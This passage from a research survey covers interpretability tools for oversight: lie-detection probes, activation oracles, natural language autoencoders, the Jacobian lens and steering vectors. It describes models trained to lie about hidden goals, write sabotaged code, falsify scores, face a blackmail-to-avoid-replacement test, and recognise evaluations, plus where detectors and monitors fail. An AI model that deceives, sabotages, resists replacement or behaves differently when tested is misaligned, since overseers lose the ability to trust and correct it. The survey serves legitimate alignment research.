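The Goldowsky-Dill probe also failed when Cooney and colleagues merely instructed a model to hide the user's gender, so training wasn't the only cause of its failures. The Did-You-Lie probe worked well on the instructed model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so it seems to have failed on the other models because they had been trained to lie. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but the comparison favours it because the researchers kept only lies in which the chain of thought showed the model's belief.

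This bias is hard to avoid. To show that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a kind of lie detection. So they can test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose.

Across 31 models instructed to lie, all the detectors tended to work better on the more capable models. Nobody has shown the same for models trained to lie.

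### Known falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of intent by trying to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues had considered this approach. It covers strategic deceivers who make false statements, and examples are much easier to collect, but it still requires knowing what the model believes.

Most of the training examples therefore contain the evidence for their labels. For example, an assistant might contradict a fact from earlier in the conversation and then answer "yes" when the user asks whether its statement was accurate. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 conversations and trained several kinds of probes on them, some of which combine activations from many tokens and six layers. To test a new statement, they ask the model whether it responded truthfully, insert the answers "Yes" and "No"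 in turn, and compare the probe's scores for the two answers.

They then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, including seven that Cooney and colleagues had trained. They counted a model's denial of a goal as a lie if it had that goal and as honest if it didn't. On five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. A probe separated them almost perfectly, which nobody could have done by reading the conversations.

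This result is much better than that of Cooney and colleagues on the same kinds of models, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also used only lies that were visible in the chain of thought. And across the eight models, the lies could be detected about as well without the probe, by comparing the probabilities of the models' own "yes" and "no" answers. This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

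One of the eight models had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs while behaving normally with customers on the free service. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies with 2% false alarms. The probe flagged only 2% of the same denials to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free customers may believe the denial. If so, the probe made no mistake, but an inspector who tested the model as a free customer would still have missed the goal.

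### What alignment proposals would gain

Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, and a strong hope that they will justify confident claims about what a model believes. The weak hope is realistic for inspection before deployment, when a company can ask a model about its goals and investigate the answers that a detector flags. The detector could also help identify statements that are misleading but literally true. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* suggests asking the model whether it answered as the user would expect if they had full information, inserting "yes" as its reply, and checking whether the detector flags that reply as a lie.

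The strong hope depends on how much inspectors can learn from a denial that the detector doesn't flag. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a goal. If their detector catches 73% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate, an unflagged denial lowers that chance to about 3%. If it catches only 5% of lies with the same false-alarm rate, the chance falls only to 9.6%. The Goldowsky-Dill probe caught 73% of lies in the role-playing test. Its balanced accuracy on trained lies was 0.52, which would mean it caught about 5% of them if its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%. Inspectors can't tell which figure applies without an example of the kind of deceptive model they fear.

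Even a perfect lie detector may not be enough for an overseer to read a model's objective, because a model can have a goal or habit without knowing about it. The Sokoban network usually takes short routes, although it doesn't store a preference for them. A language model with a similar habit could honestly deny having it. Relaxed adversarial training needs a detector that stays accurate when developers train the model against it, which is even harder to achieve.

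A lie detector could, in principle, serve as the reporter in the vault. The overseer would insert the answer "Yes, the diamond is still there" and check whether the detector flags it as false. The hidden-goal tests provide some evidence that a probe can do more than simulate a human reader, because a reader couldn't have told the true denials from the false ones. But the researchers had put those goals into the models, so they knew which denials were false. Nobody has shown that the same probe would work on facts that only the model knows.

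## Can a model's unspoken reasoning be put into words?

Probes and lie detectors test for something the overseer has already thought of. An overseer with no particular suspicion needs a tool that describes whatever an activation contains, preferably in ordinary language. Researchers have built several such tools since 2024. Their output is easy to read, and the main difficulty is knowing which parts of it to believe.

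### Decoders that answer questions

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a language model, called a decoder, to answer open-ended questions about activations. Training it required activations with correct descriptions. Nobody had a collection of these, so the researchers produced activations using instructions they chose. They gave a model an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the instruction, for example about the assistant's tone, and the decoder was trained to answer the questions from the activations. Some of the activations came only from the conversation after the instruction, so the decoder had to learn how an instruction affects later activations. It could then uncover instructions hidden from the user.

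In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a more varied set of about a million examples and called these decoders activation oracles. Some examples were questions about instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In more than half of the examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the place where the activations were recorded. These prediction examples need no labeling, so researchers can produce as many as they like from any text.

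The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add one recorded activation v at each placeholder. If h is the oracle's own activation there, the new one is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can read activations of any size.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some played Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models that secretly followed a coded instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracles were doing more than repeating their input, since the Taboo word appeared nowhere in the text and they had not been trained on activations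 from retrained models.

An oracle usually gives an answer even when the activation contains nothing relevant, because its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty. The question also indicates what a plausible answer would look like. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) saw this in oracles they had trained. When they asked one why a model had responded as it did to a question about bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about making brand names memorable. Simply rewording questions also raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10%.

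Correct answers can mislead too, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could, or rely on what it already knew. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports both problems. When an oracle answered questions about topics that Chinese models censor, it relied mostly on its own knowledge. When a model was working on a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, the oracle couldn't identify what was confusing the model. It did better on tasks closer to its training, such as detecting that someone was steering a model before the text showed any sign of it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes remedies, including better training conversations and using activations from several layers at once.

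### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced the method in May 2026. It uses two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activations come from. Each round of training has four steps:

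1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They scale h to length 1.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction loss L, the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

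The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average had a loss of 0.8 and the autoencoder had a loss of 0.2, the FVE would be 0.75.

An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, reads pieces of text and describes what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to write these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

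After the warm start, training no longer uses the descriptions. The verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation most closely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the explanations. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could copy out the text that the model had been reading. The researchers tested for a code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbaliser did sometimes quote the text that the model had been reading. In early experiments without the warm start, some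 runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The explanations are therefore readable largely because they began as imitations of Claude's guesses about what a language model thinks. The researchers acknowledge that those guesses introduce unknown biases.

### Planned rhymes and other cases

Researchers can at least test an explanation by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

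The researchers edited this explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. They added the resulting steering vector to the model's activation at the end of the first line. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat.

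Since the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", the vector might simply have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction showed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and built a steering vector as before. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it probably changed something the model used to choose one. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

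NLAs also helped researchers investigate a problem when they didn't know what question to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the Russian case, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they studied, the explanations referred to the language of the eventual reply much more than to other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

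In another case, the explanations suggested a less worrying cause than the behaviour did. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and they mentioned deception and incorrectness only in the tokens where it wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. By tracing the influence of individual features, they confirmed that the earlier answer had affected the output more strongly than the tool's result.

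### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, spoken or unspoken, that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than it would elsewhere. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model the chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to replace it. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and gave no sign of suspecting a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

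To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and produced an explanation for each. Another language model judged whether each explanation referred to a test, and the researchers flagged the transcript if at least one did. Because one explanation was enough to flag a transcript, a judge that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would raise a false alarm in about 5% of transcripts.

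They therefore needed transcripts from real use for comparison. They flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was over 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations they studied. On seven of those 10, the model never said it might be in a test. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website.

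Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test. But researchers can change the situation in ways that should make the belief stronger or weaker, and see whether the measurement changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in three ways:

- *Tests and real use.* They compared evaluations with real conversations, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.
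- *Steering.* They built a steering vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was in a test and a similar prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
- *Realism.* They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. An exam question in chemistry became a message from someone who had just analysed a sample in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the changes were small enough to be chance.

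These results support using the measurement to compare awareness between conditions, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model is 20% confident it is in a test. In the first and third comparisons, the verbaliser might be responding to the style of an exam question, even if the model has no belief about whether it is being tested. Steering is stronger evidence because the prompts stay the same.

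A low reading is weaker evidence than a high one. On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned its suspicion. The 50 tokens usually missed the part of a long response where the model mentioned it, and even explanations of tokens near that part didn't mention a test. An overseer could ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, but that relies on an honest answer and gives the model a chance to work out something it hadn't noticed at the time. Researchers have also used these readings in audits before releasing models, and given NLAs to investigators in auditing games.

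### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements. The explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims against the text the model was reading and found that statements about the general theme were more accurate than names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading for repeated themes, then checking them by another method.

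*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations contradicted the source text or had no support in it. The explanations were still informative, since a language model that read only an explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the source gave a musician's stage name and real name. The explanation correctly described a sentence about someone's real name but gave three wrong names.

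These percentages don't measure how often an NLA is wrong about what a model is thinking, because a true report of an unspoken suspicion would also have no support in the source text. But if most of the claims readers can check are unreliable, readers have little reason to trust the claims they can't check.

The two studies found different effects of further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs for Anthropic's models made false claims at a roughly constant rate as training continued. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the text more truthful.

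Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify an activation, not whether the text is true. Suppose a verbaliser mentioned King Jungjong whenever a passage was about his dynasty. The reconstructor could learn to associate the name with the dynasty, and reconstruction would be good even for passages that never mentioned the king. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise evaluates each claim separately instead of taking good reconstruction as evidence that the whole explanation is faithful.

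The loss can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. Once an explanation z is fixed, several activations may still be compatible with it. If their average is μ, and the activations and the reconstruction all have length 1, Lek and colleagues show that the smallest possible expected loss is

2 − 2‖μ‖

The smallest possible loss depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. These directions average to zero, so the smallest loss is 2. An explanation that correctly describes the activation as horizontal rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the verbaliser's loss is still 2 even though its explanation is informative.

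Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with one that removes noise from a noisy copy of the activation. Knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps, because it rules out "up" when the noisy copy lies between up and right. This version still doesn't directly reward truth, but on three models it kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

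In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model check the explanations against the source text and reward true claims near the end of training. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. The check covers only claims about the text, so it can't correct a mistaken claim about the model's reasoning.

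They also tested whether NLAs reveal things a model can't report itself. For example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was better at guessing a writer's native language from explanations of its own activations than from the writer's essay. This is a modest success at eliciting latent knowledge, though unlike in the vault problem, the researchers knew the right answers. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than Qwen from the essay alone.

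Some of these abilities declined with longer training. Explanations became less likely to mention the method Qwen had used to solve a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing think the verbaliser may replace information useful to an auditor with information that does more to reduce the loss. Developers who choose an NLA by its FVE alone could therefore get a worse tool for oversight.

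### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a simpler tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It turns an activation into a ranked list of single words or pieces of words, without using a second language model to write the text.

It improves on an older tool, the logit lens. A language model ends by multiplying its last activation by a fixed matrix, W, to get a score for every token it could write next. The logit lens applies this step to an activation h from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing:

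softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This method works quite well near the end of the network, but earlier layers represent information in a different form, so the resulting words are often meaningless.

The J-lens accounts for the layers in between by measuring how small changes to an activation affect the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two activations. The researchers compute

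J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

over many prompts, token positions t, and positions t′ at or after t. They used 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. The lens is then

softmax(W · norm(J · h))

If J left every activation unchanged, this method would be the same as the logit lens. The average includes later positions, so it covers what the model might say later as well as its next word. Averaging over prompts also removes effects specific to one context, leaving the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from an earlier layer. The researchers found that it tended to skip the intermediate steps and go straight to the answer.

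The J-lens often shows those steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally 49.

To test whether a model uses these representations, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. They then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

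The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would be weak evidence of reasoning. But swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number of legs.

The lens also revealed planned rhymes. Given a first line about a soldier marching into the night, Sonnet 4.5 wrote a second line ending in "the coming fight", and "fight" appeared in the lens before the model began that line. After the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "the morning light", so the plan affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

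Swaps are less reliable when many different questions use the same concept. Changing "France" to "China" correctly changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised that to 101. Swaps worked most often for countries and least often for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens doesn't capture how it represents them.

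### The J-space and what it leaves out

The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they account for less than 10% of the variance in activations.

This small part has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. The researchers found directions for unspoken intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the larger part outside did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they stopped the change from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

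Other tasks hardly use the J-space. When a model read a Spanish passage and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An overseer who read only the J-space could miss a harmful habit that the model carries out just as automatically. The lens also gives little information about the first third of the layers and works poorly for concepts that don't correspond to a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to score longer phrases, but someone or something must first propose them.

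The most useful results for oversight involve words that appear in a model's J-space but not in its output. Anthropic's summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model that other researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary programming requests, its J-space contained "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of the response, while an unmodified model's contained nothing similar. When Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score, "manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it wrote the false values. Sonnet 4.5's J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" as it read the blackmail scenario, before it had written anything.

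A single word doesn't reveal the model's attitude, and neither does the probe for cheese in the maze networks. "Fraud" could appear because a model is committing fraud or because it has noticed someone else's. A sentence from an NLA might show which is true, but the sentence might also be fabricated.

The reading part of the method also works outside Anthropic. The article *J-Space* (2026), published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeated it on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, but did not repeat the swap. It used a similar prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word in layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens didn't show "spider" until after layer 26.

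In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original averages over all token positions equally, including some that contribute mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and learns a weight for each, which mostly means discarding the bad groups. It also traces effects back through the layers differently and filters out spurious words. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

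The original paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness but takes no position on whether models have experiences. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache regard the J-space as strong evidence for one functional component of consciousness.

### Coverage, truthfulness and cost

| | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Jacobian lens |
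|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer has to supply | A question | Nothing beyond an activation | Nothing beyond an activation |
| What it can describe | Whatever the question asks about, if training generalises that far | Anything that helps to reconstruct the activation and fits into text | Mostly single-word concepts that the model is disposed to mention |
| Typical error | A confident answer suggested by the question | Invented details around a correct theme | Ambiguous, noisy or missing words |
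| Cost of preparing it | 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, 90 for one with 70 billion | About 580 GPU-hours for a 27-billion-parameter model, after the warm start | One calculation per model, on 100 to 1,000 prompts |
| Cost of reading one activation | A short answer from a language model | About 500 tokens from a language model | A few matrix multiplications |

The resources needed to run an NLA limit how much of a model's activity an overseer can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it impractical to explain every token in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens, and infeasible to do so throughout a model's reinforcement learning. This is a serious limitation for proposals that require oversight during training. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of explanations needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and explaining the average.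 This made it easier to detect when a model had fabricated a long passage, as long as the average didn't extend beyond the passage. But it made secret words in the Taboo game harder to find, because they were readable mainly at one token. The right number of tokens to average therefore depends on what the overseer is looking for, which they may not know in advance.

What an NLA finds also depends on which layers it reads. For some of the Taboo models, the secret word was easier to read from an early layer than from the layer on which Bazzani and Mossing had trained their NLA. An NLA that received activations from 28 layers at once found these words more often. Some information may still be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even if other tools can detect it. This would be dangerous for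 relaxed adversarial training, which depends on knowing about such triggers.

An overseer who has an earlier version of a model can narrow the search by comparing the two. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of copies trained to play Taboo, then used an NLA to explain the difference. The explanations revealed the secret word for most of the copies. The overseer wouldn't need to guess what had changed, but the comparison would miss anything already present in the earlier version.

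Knowing what a model represents is also different from knowing why it acted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools help people or agents predict the effect of changing a prompt. They collected unexpected behaviours, such as a coding error caused by misleading parameter names, and measured whether particular edits to the prompt made each behaviour more or less common. AI agents then predicted the results from the original transcript. Agents that could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE predicted no better than agents that had only the transcript. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were both already visible, but almost never the causal connection between them.

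Most of these behaviours were simple, and the test didn't include the J-lens. The tools may be more useful for detecting a hidden suspicion or an attempt to conceal something, which a transcript might not show. But claims about what a model believed often imply that the belief caused its behaviour. If a company reports that its model broke a rule because it thought it had permission, the report is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the rule without that belief. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues recommend treating such readings as suggestive until someone has changed the prompt or the activations and seen what the model does.

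## Can goals and traits be changed by editing internals?

In most alignment proposals, developers who find a bad objective inside a model discard the model or retrain it. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes changing the objective more directly, by finding where the model stores its goal and replacing it with a different one. Researchers have since edited the goals of a small maze-solving agent and the personalities of language models, though with much simpler methods than Wentworth's plan would need.

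### Retargeting the search

A satellite navigation system uses the same route-finding program for every destination, so a driver can redirect it by changing one entry. Wentworth's plan, which he calls retargeting the search, assumes that advanced AI systems will contain something similar. Researchers would align such a system in three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue.
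2. Find its general-purpose search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

For the plan to work, the system must have a suitable concept, such as human values, the user's intent, or corrigibility (accepting correction). It must also contain a search process that can work towards many different targets.

If both assumptions hold, developers no longer have an inner alignment problem, because they set the objective themselves instead of hoping that training produces it. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth estimates only a roughly 10% chance that developers could succeed through training alone, by rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear. One reason is that a model would also learn its raters' systematic errors.

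He also lists problems with his plan. Developers would probably have to repeat the edit during training, while the search was still forming, so that a misaligned system didn't emerge first. They would still have to choose a good target, which is the outer alignment problem. And he wouldn't want to try the plan on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

### Objections about the search

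Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the systems people should worry about would work by search. In the comments on Wentworth's post, he argued that search takes too much computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work would be coming up with good plans to compare. Changing how the model makes its final choice wouldn't help much if every plan on the list served the old goal.

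Wentworth replied that a search doesn't have to consider every option. A* search, a standard algorithm, explores the most promising partial plans first, using an estimate of how far each one is from the goal. This estimate can come from a simplified version of the problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide for any start and destination. A system could therefore have shortcuts that depend on its environment but not on its goal.

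The two then realized they had been imagining different systems. Shah had pictured one large search with a single fixed goal, where training would strongly favor shortcuts that suit only that goal. Wentworth had pictured a system that calls a search process for each problem it has to solve, including subproblems. He proposed retargeting only the outermost call, so that the system could still set itself subproblems in pursuit of its new goal. Shah saw no strong reason why this would fail, but he still expected real systems to be tuned to the tasks they had trained on, with search in a minor role.

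Another commenter made a similar point with the chess program Stockfish. Its search could serve any goal, but its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames are useful only for winning. Anyone who wanted Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible would have to replace those rules and tables. Wentworth largely accepted that training favours specialised systems, but he thought the most dangerous systems would be general ones. The commenter answered that people are general too, but much better at some tasks than others. A model retargeted at human values might pursue them so inefficiently that it lost out to models nobody had retargeted.

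The Sokoban networks give each side some support. They do plan, but they plan with filters that training shaped for a single game.

Shah also preferred other proposals because they can make use of poor interpretability tools. In a debate between two models, one could point out that its opponent's neurons for dangerous pathogens were active, even if nobody understood anything else about the opponent. That information is no use for retargeting a search, which requires finding both the search and the target.

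### Objections about the target

Wentworth didn't expect researchers to often find a ready-made concept of the right goal inside a model. They would more likely have to build the goal out of the model's own concepts. He guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express this way than "human values", but he thought it would take experiments to find out.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* adds that it is difficult to specify what the target refers to. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree itself to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a variable in that person's picture of the world, and a model's concept of the tree is likewise part of the model's picture. A carelessly written target could reward the model for changing its picture instead of tending the tree.

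Wentworth proposes developing a theory of abstraction before attempting the edit. He thinks that without one, methods such as ROME, which researchers used for the Eiffel Tower edits, look for concepts in the wrong units. Retargeting would fail if capable models turned out not to contain a general-purpose search, but a successful theory would still give researchers much better tools for reading models.

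Retargeting was still the plan in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), but the theory was far from complete. Natural latents describe which information a good summary of a physical system must carry, but not how a trained network will represent it, so researchers can't use them to locate a concept inside a network. A reader of the update also objected that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built, and may not be natural for an AI. This objection applies most strongly to human values as a target, and less to a target such as following the user's intentions, which any system that deals with people has some reason to represent.

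*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests an approach that doesn't require finding the model's search process. Researchers who could read all of a model's knowledge could keep that knowledge, discard the rest of the model and train a new decision-making part to pursue a target they chose. The new part wouldn't inherit any objectives the old one had formed. But the researchers would still need to find the target in the model's knowledge, and would again rely on training to make the new part pursue it.

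### Adding a vector to an activation

Experiments so far have mostly used a simpler kind of edit. While the model runs, researchers take the activation h at some layer and replace it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a steering vector and α sets the strength and direction of the push. They usually obtain v from two contrasting sets of prompts, one that brings out a property and one that brings out its opposite:

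v = (average h with the property) − (average h without it)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) with the property and (1, 1) without it. Then v is (2, 0). The edit changes an activation of (1.5, 4) to (3.5, 4) if α = 1 and to (−0.5, 4) if α = −1. The second number stays the same because its average is the same in both sets.

The vector includes every average difference between the sets, even those the researchers didn't intend. If a model's flattering answers were also longer than its other answers, a vector for flattery would partly be a vector for length.

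A small α may have no visible effect, but a large one gives the later layers activations unlike any they received in training. The model may then write strangely or lose some of its ability.

### The maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the two, always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances, including the straight-line distance between the cheese and the point where the mouse had to choose, was right 82.4% of the time. The network therefore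 seemed to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese and replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the mouse mainly, though not entirely, through the cheese's position.

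The simplest edit set one number out of 32,768, a single entry in one of the channels, to +5.5. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probability, per step, that the mouse would take the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The measure is strict because any detour or pause lowers the average. A mouse with a probability of 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without an error only about 1% of the time.

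Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target with the edits, and so were squares in larger mazes. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

They also built steering vectors for the same network. One was the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Another vector, for the top-right corner, drew the mouse towards the corner when added but didn't keep it away when subtracted. A vector that works when added may therefore fail when subtracted, and vice versa.

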